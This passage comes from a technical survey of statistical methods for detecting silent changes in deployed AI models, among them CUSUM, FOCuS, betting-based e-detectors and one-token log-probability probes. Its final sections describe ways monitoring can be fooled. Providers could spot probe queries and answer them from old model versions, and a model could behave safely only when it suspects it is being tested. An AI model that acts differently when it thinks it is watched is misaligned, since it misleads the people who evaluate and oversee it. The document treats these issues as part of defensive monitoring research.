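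The *double CUSUM* does not need a threshold for each series. Cho (2016), in *Change-point detection in panel data via double CUSUM statistic*, sorts the sizes of the N contrasts at each date, with the largest first. One version then computes, for each k from 1 to N,

D_k = √[k(2N − k)/(2N)] × [average of the k largest − (sum of the others)/(2N − k)].

The test statistic is the highest D_k over all dates and all values of k, so the data determine how many series to combine. D_1 acts much like the maximum and D_N like the average. Suppose each of 20 independent series has an expected contrast of 2, far below a threshold of 4.0. D_20 would be about 6.4 at the true date. If nothing had changed, it would be about 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.4.

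*Sparse projection* combines the series themselves. If the analyst knew how much each series shifted, the best single series to search would be a sum of them all, each weighted in proportion to its shift. *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection* (Wang and Samworth, 2016) estimates these weights from the table of contrasts for every series and date, with a penalty that favours zero weights for most series. It then searches the combined series with an ordinary method. One of the paper's simulations had 1,000 series of 2,000 values, and at the first change 40 of the series shifted by about 0.1 standard deviations each. With 500 values on each side, the expected contrast is about 1.6 in one affected series but 10 in the ideal weighted sum. The method placed all three changes in the simulation close to their true dates.

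Safety metrics from the same service are probably correlated, because they share servers and often a grader. If every pair among 20 equally noisy series has a correlation of 0.3, their average is as noisy as the average of only three independent series. Cho therefore sets the threshold with a bootstrap, which generates artificial series with no change but with correlations similar to those in the real series. A grader that becomes stricter would still shift many metrics at once, and pooling them would strengthen the false impression that the AI system's behaviour had changed.

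### One score per release

An audit of a series of open models may have only one score per release, perhaps a dozen in all. The expected contrast is largest when the shift comes after the sixth score, and even then it is only 1.7 times the shift in standard deviations. The formula that gives a threshold of 4.0 for 120 scores gives 2.9 for 12. To have a 90% chance of detection, a shift after the sixth score would have to be 2.4 standard deviations, and one that came with the latest release would have to be 4.4.

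These figures assume that the auditor knows how noisy the scores are, but the auditor cannot estimate that from one score for each of 12 models. Every release may have its own true level, in which case the record contains 11 changes and each segment has only one score. The differences between neighbouring scores then mix real changes with noise, and a search cannot separate them.

But the auditor already knows the release dates and can compare neighbouring releases directly. Dividing a 5% risk of a false alarm among 11 comparisons gives a λ of 2.8. With one run of 500 prompts per release and refusal rates near 90%, comparing the averages would detect a fall of about 8 points with 90% power. Four runs per release would reduce the detectable fall to about 4 points, and comparing answers prompt by prompt could reduce it further.

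## Raising an alarm while results are still arriving

A tester who wants to catch a silent change while it still affects users has to decide after each new score whether to raise an alarm. The false alarm rate stated for an offline method applies to a single search of a finished record, so it no longer holds if the tester reruns the method every day. Suppose the tester compares the average score since an announced update with a known old level, with a 5% risk of false alarm each time, and repeats the test after each new score. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% after ten scores and 37% after 100, and it keeps rising. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* describes this problem in commercial monitoring, where small error rates add up over many tests until staff grow tired of alarms.

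Online methods therefore use different measures of error. The *average time to a false alarm*, which statisticians call the average run length, is the average number of scores before an alarm in a series that never changes. Researchers usually average the detection delay over the cases with no false alarm before the change, as in Saha and Ramdas (2026), *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. A higher threshold lengthens both the time to a false alarm and the detection delay. One false alarm per 1,000 scores means one every 2.7 years with daily tests and one every six weeks with hourly tests.

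The average wait for a false alarm can also hide a bad monitor. If a monitor raises a false alarm at the first score half the time and at the 1,999th score otherwise, its average wait is 1,000 scores. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, therefore argues for methods that also limit the chance of an early false alarm. A tester could instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but the threshold then has to rise as the record grows, so late changes take longer to detect.

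### Page's CUSUM

Page's method from 1954 keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. In its simplest form, the tester knows the old level f₀, the noise σ and the size Δ of the fall to look for. The total starts at zero, and after each score X_t it becomes

Q_t = max{0, Q_{t−1} + (Δ/σ²) × (f₀ − Δ/2 − X_t)}.

The added term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It is positive when the score is closer to the new level than to the old one. If refusals fall from 90% to 87% and the daily noise is 2.12 points, each score adds (88.5 − score)/1.5, so a score of 87% adds 1 and a score of 90% subtracts 1. The total cannot go below zero, so a long run of good scores does not delay the alarm when scores later fall.

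An alarm threshold of log A guarantees an average of at least A evaluations before a false alarm. For one false alarm per 1,000 evaluations, the threshold is log(1000), or 6.9. After a fall of 1.41 standard deviations, each score adds an average of 1.41²/2, or about 1, to the running total, so the alarm takes about 7 evaluations. The actual time between false alarms is longer than the guaranteed minimum, at about 5,200 evaluations by a standard approximation. Lowering the threshold to 5.3 would reduce it to 1,000 and shorten the delay to about 6 evaluations.

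Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 (log 10) evaluations to the detection delay. The size of the shift matters much more, since a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

The tester rarely knows that size in advance. The table uses the same approximation to compare two monitors, each with one false alarm per 1,000 evaluations. One is designed to detect a three-point fall and the other a one-point fall.

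| Actual fall | Average delay, set for 3 points | Average delay, set for 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 2 | 4 |
| 3 points | 6 | 8 |
| 1.5 points | 24 | 19 |
| 1 point | 60 | 34 |
| 0.5 points | 210 | 100 |

If the actual fall is less than half the assumed one, the total tends to shrink even after the change, and only a chance run of noise can set off the alarm. Setting the monitor for a small fall is usually safer, because it works almost as well when the fall turns out to be large.

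Correlated noise is more damaging. With φ = 0.5, the long-run variance triples, so the threshold has to be roughly three times as high to keep false alarms equally rare. That lengthens the delay from 7 evaluations to about 21. Using a likelihood that models the correlation exactly would shorten it to about 18, because the first score after the fall is more informative than later ones.

### A public monitor that uses Page-Hinkley

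The website AI Stupid Level uses the Page-Hinkley test, a variant of Page's CUSUM, to monitor commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *How we test AI models and detect drift* gives the site's rules in full. Every four hours, each model attempts seven coding tasks seven times each. Once a day, most models also complete four long reasoning sessions and nine tool-use tasks on a real computer system. The site runs separate detectors on the daily results for coding, reasoning and tool use.

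On a scale of 0 to 100 points, the detector computes

m_t = m_{t−1} + (average so far − X_t − 1)

and raises an alarm when m_t is more than 30 points above its lowest value so far. Measuring from the lowest value has the same effect as Page's reset to zero. The main difference is that the average of the scores since the last reset replaces the known old level. The tolerance of one point per day is half of two points, so in Page's terms the detector is set for a two-point fall.

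A lasting fall of five points adds about four points a day and should reach 30 in about eight days. This agrees with the site's simulations, which inject a fall into an otherwise stable series and count how often the detector finds it within 30 days.

| Daily noise (standard deviation) | 3-point fall | 5-point fall | 10-point fall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91%, 18 days | 100%, 8 days | 100%, 3 days | None in 44,000 days |
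| 3 points | 88%, 15 days | 100%, 7 days | 100%, 3 days | One per 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84%, 11 days | 98%, 5 days | 99%, 2 days | One per 180 days |

The detector misses lasting falls of about two points or less, partly because the running average slowly adjusts to the new level. The false alarm rates also look like those for independent noise, since the approximation for independent errors gives one false alarm per 170 days when the noise is five points, close to the simulated figure. Even mild correlation between real daily scores would make false alarms more frequent.

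Tool-use scores are noisier, with a typical spread of 3.9 points, so their threshold is 50 points and the total has to stay above it for three daily runs. This cuts the expected false alarms across all models from about two a month to one every three or four months, but it also means the detector finds a three-point fall within 30 days less than half the time.

A faster check runs two small coding problems every hour. It compares the last 6 hours and the last 24 hours separately with the previous week, and raises an alarm if the score has fallen by at least 12 points with a p-value below 0.01. According to AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, the check caught all 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50 points, with a median delay of four hours. With 25 models, the check makes 1,200 comparisons a day, so the 12-point minimum provides much of the protection against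 false alarms.

An earlier version had no significance test and raised an alarm whenever the 24-hour average fell by 10%. In September 2026, the site retracted all 446 incidents that this rule had produced. On November 8, all 75 of the slower detectors were active and none had raised an alarm.

These detectors track capability rather than safety. The site also sends each model one of 18 adversarial safety prompts every four hours, but does not list a drift detector for the results. Six answers a day would be too few to detect a small change quickly. If a model handled 90% of these prompts safely, Page's CUSUM, set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 days, would take about 86 days to detect a fall to 87%.

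### Testing every recent window at once

Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, remove the need to guess the size of the shift. Their method, FOCuS, is an online counterpart of the offline multiscale tests. When the old level is known, it computes

P_t = the largest value of |sum of the last w deviations from the old level| / (σ√w) over all window lengths w.

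Short windows are better for finding large, recent falls, and long ones for small falls that began weeks ago. The paper proves that P_t²/2 equals the highest total that Page's CUSUM would reach over all possible shift sizes. In simulations, a set of 20 fixed windows did worst. Running Page's CUSUM for a grid of ten shift sizes detected the change slightly sooner than P_t when the true shift matched one of those sizes, but could be much slower otherwise.

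Checking every window after each score would be slow for very long records. FOCuS saves time by discarding start dates that can never again give the largest test statistic. On a plot of the running sum of the scores against time, it only needs to keep the start dates at the corners of the curve's convex hull. After a million scores, fewer than 15 remain on average for each direction of change. A daily test does not need this shortcut, but it still benefits from having a choice of windows.

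FOCuS can also estimate the old level from the scores themselves, but a short history then limits which changes it can detect. With 60 scores from before the change, a one-point fall in the refusal example has an expected contrast of at most 3.7, however long the tester waits afterwards.

*focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes software that includes the algorithm. To set a threshold, the tester simulates many unchanged series, records the highest contrast each one reaches, and picks a value that only 1% of them exceed. For 100,000 independent scores and changes in one direction, this gives a threshold of 5.6, compared with the usual offline threshold of 4.8 for a series of that length.

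The software has versions for pass/fail results and for autoregressive noise. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection for Exponential Family* (2023) also tests the pass/fail case. The autoregressive version treats the first few scores after a possible change separately, because subtracting the predictable part of each score and then running ordinary FOCuS would lose power on those early scores, when a fast alarm is most useful.

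After an alarm, the monitor needs a new baseline, or it will keep reporting the same change. FOCuS estimates when the change occurred, and Romano, Eckley and colleagues restart the method from that point, so the new baseline begins with the scores between the change and the alarm. They also raise the threshold to prevent bursts of false alarms. If changes occur at scores 200 and 300, for example, they multiply the threshold at the second alarm by log(300)/log(100), or 1.24. On records of processor use from Amazon servers, a version of FOCuS that limits the influence of outliers produced 7 false detections, compared with 13 for a neural-network detector designed for such data.

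A new baseline is imprecise at first because it rests on few results. If an alarm comes seven days after a three-point fall and the service then recovers, the expected contrast for the recovery is at most 3.7. A tester who expects temporary faults should therefore also check for a return to the old level, which is known more precisely from the longer record.

### Evidence as winnings

Another group of methods treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. The tester starts with one unit of wealth and stakes part of it on each new answer, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If it is true, the tester cannot gain on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A large gain is therefore evidence against the claim. The 1 in 20 limit holds however often the tester checks the results and whenever the tester stops.

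Suppose the claim is that a service complies with at most 10% of harmful requests. One fair bet doubles the bettor's wealth after each harmful answer and multiplies it by 8/9 after each refusal. At a compliance rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. At 20%, wealth typically grows by 4.5% per answer and reaches 20 after about 67 answers. At 13%, it typically shrinks because the stakes are too high for so small a violation. The bettor may adjust the stakes using past answers, as long as each bet is placed before the next answer arrives.

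A single bettor is poorly suited to a late change. After 1,000 answers at a rate of 10%, this bettor would typically have about 10⁻¹⁶ units left, and would need over 800 answers at the new rate of 20% just to get back to one unit. *E-detectors*, which *E-detectors* (2022) introduced, solve this by adding a new bettor with one unit at every step. One version tracks their combined wealth:

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (multiplier for the new result).

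If the monitor raises an alarm when M_t reaches b, the average time to a false alarm is at least b, and the chance of a false alarm within the first t results is at most t/b. With b = 1,000, that chance is at most 3% for the first 30 results. Another version tracks only the richest bettor's wealth. When the multipliers are likelihood ratios, the logarithm of that wealth gives Page's CUSUM, which explains CUSUM's guarantee at a threshold of log(1000).

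Saha and Ramdas extend e-detectors to cases where the tester doesn't know the old level, the new level, or the direction of the change. If the noise is normally distributed and the history is long enough, the delay is still roughly log(A)/(Δ²/2σ²), the formula that gives 7 evaluations for the refusal example.

### The behavioural shift audit

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to the question of whether a model still behaves like the version that an auditor approved. The auditor needs only to send prompts and read the answers. The test has five steps:

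1. Send the same new prompts to the approved model and the current one.
2. Score each answer from 0 to 1 for the behaviour of interest, such as toxicity.
3. Use a small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, to bet on how the two sets of scores differ.
4. Multiply the wealth by the result of the bet, and report a change if it reaches 20 (for a 5% false alarm risk).
5. Otherwise, retrain the network with the new scores and continue.

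The audit also has a tolerance, ε, for differences too small to matter. Without one, the test would eventually flag even a trivial difference. The size of a difference is the largest gap that any permitted network produces between its average outputs on the two sets of scores. The test divides the wealth by exp(ε) after each prompt, which cancels any gain from a difference of ε or less.

To test detection of changes in toxicity, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Detecting more strongly altered versions took fewer prompts, often a few hundred. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below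 5% over 4,000 prompts.

They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, none meant to make it toxic, and its average toxicity rose in every case. The most toxic version, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, surpassed a model that others had deliberately trained to refuse less. With ε set to 0.0038, the difference produced by changing only the sampling settings, the test detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. It detected them less often as ε approached the actual difference, as intended.

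The change was easier to detect in the translation experiment. Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0072, the difference between giving Llama 3 a plain prompt and giving it one with worked examples. They compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a different model built for many languages. Llama 3 averaged 0.17 and Aya 0.30 on BLEU, which scores translation quality by overlap with reference translations. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

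A commercial provider may withdraw the approved version, so an outside auditor would have to save thousands of that version's answers beforehand and use each one only once. The audit also compares two fixed models, so it should restart at regular intervals. With ε at 0.0038, a thousand prompts without a change would divide the wealth by about 45, and evidence of a later change would first have to make up that loss. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, such as a hidden backdoor.

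### Risk limits and dependence

A tester may care more about whether a service has become too risky than about whether it has changed. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) use a betting-based statistical test of the claim that the expected risk is below a fixed limit at every step. The method allows the risk to jump, drift or fluctuate, and the results need not be independent. They test it on outlier detection and on models that predict a set of possible answers. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* describes software with a similar aim for deployed generative AI. The software combines scores from an automatic grader with a small number of human labels.

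Correlated noise can still trigger alarms when the monitor does not assume independence. If server conditions push the expected risk above the limit for three days, the claim that risk stays within the limit is false on those days, and the monitor may correctly raise an alarm even though the long-term average is within the limit. A tester who wants to ignore such episodes has to set a higher limit.

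*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for changes that nobody thought to measure. It works on the text itself and keeps updating its estimate of what has changed, in one version by having a language model propose concepts to check. The monitor compares new texts with a set saved before monitoring began, and in the experiments as few as 30 saved texts kept false alarms under control. On three real datasets, one of them from an AI system that writes clinical notes, monitors that adapted in this way detected shifts faster than fixed ones. Such a monitor might have detected GPT-4o's sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's deployment tests measured.

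| Method | What it assumes about dependence |
|---|---|
| Page's CUSUM, basic FOCuS | Independent errors |
| Autoregressive FOCuS | Each error depends on a few earlier ones, in a way that is known or estimated beforehand |
| Richter and colleagues | Independently drawn prompts |
| Saha and Ramdas | Independent scores, with a separate version for yes/no results that depend on the previous one |
| Zhou and colleagues | Independent texts, and a separate saved set from before any change |
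| Timans and colleagues | No independence, but expected risk must stay below the limit at every step |

### From the alarm to the date

Page's CUSUM detects a three-point fall after about 7 evaluations, while an offline search needs 28 on each side of the change. CUSUM does not extract more evidence from the scores. It is given the old level, which the offline search must estimate from equally few scores, and this reduces the 28 to 14. Accepting even odds of detection instead of 90% reduces the 14 to 8, and a slightly lower threshold accounts for the rest.

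The offline search is better at reconstructing what happened, because there may be only a week of scores from after the change when an alarm is raised. Page's CUSUM gives a rough date for the change, which is the last time its total was zero. Estimates of the size of the fall tend to be too large at this point, as with any change that has only just passed a threshold.

A tester can use the alarm to decide when to collect more data. In the refusal example, sending about 1,050 extra prompts on the day of the alarm would confirm a three-point fall 90% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The answers have to be new because the old ones were selected for looking bad. A signal that takes less compute to measure, such as a shift in the probabilities of individual tokens, could also trigger this run.

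If the fall is confirmed, the tester keeps to the normal schedule for another week or two, then runs an offline method on the whole record to estimate the date of the change, with an interval. The online monitor can restart from that date. Running the offline search every few months, even without an alarm, is also worthwhile because it may find a brief dip or a second change that the online monitor missed while it was building a new baseline. The threshold for these searches should allow for their repetition.

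## What monitoring of deployed models has found

Most of what outsiders know about unannounced changes to deployed models comes from signals that have little to do with safety. A safety evaluation takes hundreds of prompts, but a tester can request a single token to check whether a service still computes the same probabilities. Researchers have run such checks every hour for months on nearly 200 services, while published comparisons of safety scores mostly cover two or three dates.

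### One token an hour

Some providers return, along with each answer, the logarithms of the highest probabilities that the model gave to candidate tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to detect changes. Their prompt is the single letter "x", and they request one token of output. Batching and hardware make the log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages:

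1. Send the prompt N times in each of two periods.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list of top tokens, give it the lowest log probability in that list.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages. The test statistic S is the average of these differences over all tokens.

To get a p-value, the program repeatedly shuffles the 2N responses between the two periods and counts how often the shuffled S is at least as large as the original S. The choice of prompt hardly matters, because further training usually changes all of a model's weights and so affects its answers to unrelated prompts.

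To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models. They made 58 variants of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters by training the model further (in the mildest case for one step on one conversation), removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them. Each detection method is scored by its AUC, the probability that comparing the original with a variant gives a higher statistic than comparing the original with itself. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless method and 1 for a perfect one.

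| Method | What it sends | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x", for one token of output | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Small MMLU test | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, for 50 tokens of output each | 0.670 | $146 |

Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2025, compares whole answers. It counts the positions where the tokens of two answers differ, and checks whether answers from different periods differ more than answers from the same period.

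The 95% intervals for the first two AUCs overlap widely, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is its lower cost. The costs assume one sample an hour at the price of GPT-4.1. Each test in the benchmark used ten samples from each period, so at that rate a monitor would need ten hours to collect the samples for one period. DailyBench, an earlier project that ran ordinary benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

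The main limitation is access. Of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, only 23% returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one model offered by one provider.)

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of these also appeared on a second endpoint for the same model, with one endpoint free and the other paid. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37, and their rate was higher even after allowing for their larger share of the endpoints. A hosting company can still change how it runs a model whose weights are public. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.27 a year, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, or 1.08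 a year.

The alarm rule flagged no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years of data from OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, and the rule detects only sufficiently large changes.

The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed what had happened in any particular case.

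### What the alarm rule can and cannot catch

For each hour, the field study's program computed S between two adjacent windows of 24 samples. It flagged a change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, with the average and standard deviation taken over 100 values. This is a moving-sum method with a single window length, and it did not use the p-values.

An S of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical token in the list has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The researchers chose 1.0 as the minimum to filter out small shifts, so the AUC of 0.915 does not apply to the monitor they deployed.

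A limit of twelve standard deviations does not imply any particular false-alarm rate. The standard deviation is a rough estimate, because neighbouring values of S share nearly all their data and 100 hourly values cover only about two separate 48-hour comparisons. Even if it were exact, the strongest guarantee that holds for every distribution is that S would exceed the limit in at most one check in 145, or up to 60 hours per endpoint per year. The true rate is probably far lower, but the study gives no estimate. Running the same rule on unchanged models under realistic server traffic would provide one.

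The published description also leaves open whether the 100 values include the most recent hours. If they do, a lasting change raises the threshold for detecting it, because S climbs over 24 hours as the new samples fill the later window, and those rising values increase both the average and the standard deviation. At its peak, S would be fewer than four standard deviations above the average, however large the change. Only a very large change could set off the alarm, and only during the first few hours of the climb.

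Using a single window length can also miss short changes and slow drifts. A change that lasts 16 hours, as Grok's did in July 2025, fills only two thirds of a 24-hour window, so it would have to be 1.5 times as large to reach the minimum. If the average log probabilities moved steadily by 3.0 over 30 days, adjacent days would differ by only 0.1. A method that also compared longer periods could find that drift, or a lasting shift of 0.5, provided its thresholds allowed for correlated noise. The 37 flagged changes are best treated as candidates for large, sudden shifts that lasted most of a day or longer.

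### Prompts on the edge between two answers

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues developed a second method, B3IT, for services that do not return log probabilities. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

Suppose that two tokens lead and that the model's raw score for the first exceeds its score for the second by g. At temperature T, the model picks the first with probability

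p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)).

Suppose two tokens have equal logits, so the model picks each 50% of the time. If a small update puts the first token's logit ahead by 0.02, the probability of picking it rises to 50.5% at a temperature of 1, a change that would take tens of thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%. If the first token had instead already led by 1.0, the model would pick it practically every time at the lower temperature, both before and after the update.

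For a small change δ in the gap, the evidence from each answer is proportional to p(1 − p)δ²/T². When the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the evidence grows without limit as T approaches zero. When one token is clearly favoured, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T², so the evidence approaches zero. The paper proves this for any number of tied tokens and for almost every small change to the weights. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and the other sources of variation at temperature zero make them common enough to use.

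To find border inputs, the program sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples 50 answers to each one as a reference. A later check sends five border inputs three times each.

The simplest test flags a change whenever a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. With only three new samples per prompt, this would cause too many false alarms. If a prompt has two answers that remain equally likely, three samples will all match 25% of the time, so at least one of five such prompts would appear to have changed in 76% of checks. The researchers instead measure the distance between the old and new answer frequencies for each prompt and average it over the five prompts.

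This version reached an AUC of 0.9 on an extended TinyChange with nine models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing at temperature zero scored 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The low score for model equality testing in the earlier comparison was therefore partly due to the settings.

The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. Continuous monitoring, which had started earlier with a different selection, checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes. A change counted only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. When an exact tie between two tokens collapses to one of them, the distance is exactly 0.5, so passing the threshold usually takes something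 more, such as a new token on at least one prompt.

One of the eight changes has a public explanation. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters, and listed the switch in its changelog. Two others, on different hosts of DeepSeek-V3-0324, may reflect a similar replacement that Together AI had announced for that model six days before. The Mistral replacement is the best evidence that the method detects real changes in commercial services. It also shows that a publicly listed change can still surprise customers who do not read the changelog. Chauvin writes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them, and that the monitoring continues.

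### Safety scores at two or three dates

Direct comparisons of safety behaviour have found large differences between versions, but they cover too few dates to locate an unannounced change. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) audited three successive generations of each of four open model lines: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They gave every model the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, and worded each question in three ways.

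Scores changed by an average of 8.00 points, up or down, from one model generation to the next. In simulations where the true scores never changed, the average was 2.22 points, so the observed changes were 3.6 times as large. Scores fell in 47.5% of the comparisons. On a yes/no test derived from the refusal benchmark XSTest, Yi's score rose from 51.6% to 74.7% over its three generations, while Qwen's fell from 74.2% to 63.7%.

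The audit covered announced releases, some with more parameters than their predecessors, so it does not measure silent changes. It shows that one generation's safety score poorly predicts the next generation's. Its simulation also treats answers to the same questions as independent, and Fan and colleagues did not keep the individual answers needed for a question-by-question comparison.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found what may be a silent change in ChatGPT-5. It compared API tests from October 2025 with results from that August under the same model name. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The August results came from the original run of the benchmark, so a difference in set-up could have contributed. However, GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which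 makes a general change in the test a less likely explanation.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also tested models in two phases, covering eight releases. Neither study has enough test dates for change-point detection to be useful.

### Change-point methods on other AI series

Some researchers have applied methods that detect multiple changes to longer records of AI behaviour, though not to safety scores. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, sampled posts about every six hours for two months from Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents talk to each other. PELT, which finds the best fit for a given penalty per change, detected 12 changes in a series measuring how similar the posts in each sample were. Dividing the penalty by √3 gave 22 changes, and multiplying it by √3 gave five.

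Correlation between samples may explain many of these changes. After removing a linear trend, Kopteva estimated that the correlation decays with a time constant of 10.8 hours, which implies a correlation of about 0.6 between neighbouring samples. The long-run variance would then be about four times the variance of a single sample, while the largest penalty was only 1.7 times the selected one. Even the five remaining changes could therefore be noise, although real shifts would also have raised the estimated correlation. Kopteva calls them candidate boundaries and asks for a matching change in another measure before treating one as real.

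*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) looked for changes during training. The researchers saved copies of a small model between steps 100 and 30,800 and measured whether it preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones in 67 categories. For nine categories that the model learned late, one detection method put the change at step 20,367 on average and another put it at step 6,994.

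The two methods probably disagree partly because the first compares averages without the square-root factor in the standard contrast, and omitting it favours dates near the ends of the record. Among the categories with published dates, nearly all of the first method's dates fall before step 3,100 or after step 17,000, while all of the other method's dates fall between steps 3,450 and 9,750.

Two other papers suggest change-point detection but do not test it on a time series of safety measurements. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it to find the model version at which a behaviour such as refusal shifts, so that researchers can study the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes online detection for a stream of interactions and notes that, after an alarm, error rates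 calibrated on earlier data may no longer be valid.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a multiscale or wavelet change-point method to a series of safety scores from a deployed AI system. Support for these methods comes from mathematics, simulations and records from other fields.

### When a change is a change in safety

Neither of the tracking studies reports a safety evaluation of the endpoints it flagged, and many of the changes may have been harmless. On one endpoint of the host Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. New processors or lower numerical precision could also set off an alarm, and customers usually cannot check whether either has changed. Of the seven hosting companies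 that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes the precision at which it runs each model.

A monitor can also miss a change that matters for safety. Safety behaviour depends partly on filters and routing, which may act only on certain requests. If a provider loosens a filter that screens requests about weapons, the answer to the prompt "x" stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues argue that the vast majority of realistic changes alter parameters that affect the first token. That may be true of changes to the model, but it does not cover changes to filters or routing.

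A confirmed change in a model's refusal rate does not by itself show whether the model has become safer. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 141 biology prompts to three versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had usually answered, and answered none that version 4.6 had refused. The refusal rate rose from 32.9% to 76.6% for legitimate research requests, but was already 100% for requests with potential for misuse. A change-point method would correctly report a large shift in the overall refusal rate, but an auditor who used that rate as a safety metric would wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

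*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* places refusals in the lowest category of its harmfulness scale, so a model that refuses more often scores as less harmful even if its other answers are unchanged. Monitoring could avoid this by tracking three separate series: refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and the harmfulness of the remaining answers.

The grader is another possible cause. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.5 as the grader raised scores on the same essays by 45 points. Replacing 4.5 with 4.6 then lowered them by 133 points, or about two thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria. Past grader updates are therefore a poor guide to whether the next one will raise or lower scores.

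### Services and models that recognise the test

A provider could recognise monitoring queries, since few ordinary users send the letter "x" every hour, and keep answering them from an old version of the model. It could also store the old log probabilities for a few short prompts and return those. Chauvin and colleagues argue that either trick could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being discovered would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Their study reports no case of a provider doing either. Providers can also obstruct monitoring without deceiving anyone. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks there more expensive. It did not add this requirement to its own API.

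The model may also recognise that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested would bias an evaluation series if it changed the model's behaviour. In the worst case, the model behaves safely whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations and never with ordinary users, a ten-point fall in safe behaviour among users would lower the test score by only 0.4 points. More prompts and longer records would reduce noise but not this bias. An update that made the model better at recognising tests could also cause the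 opposite error, raising its score without any change in how it treats users.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Kaplan cites work finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. In his own experiments, answers to the questions that looked most like tests shifted at least as much as answers to the others after harmful training. However, he used two small open models and does not rule out an effect.

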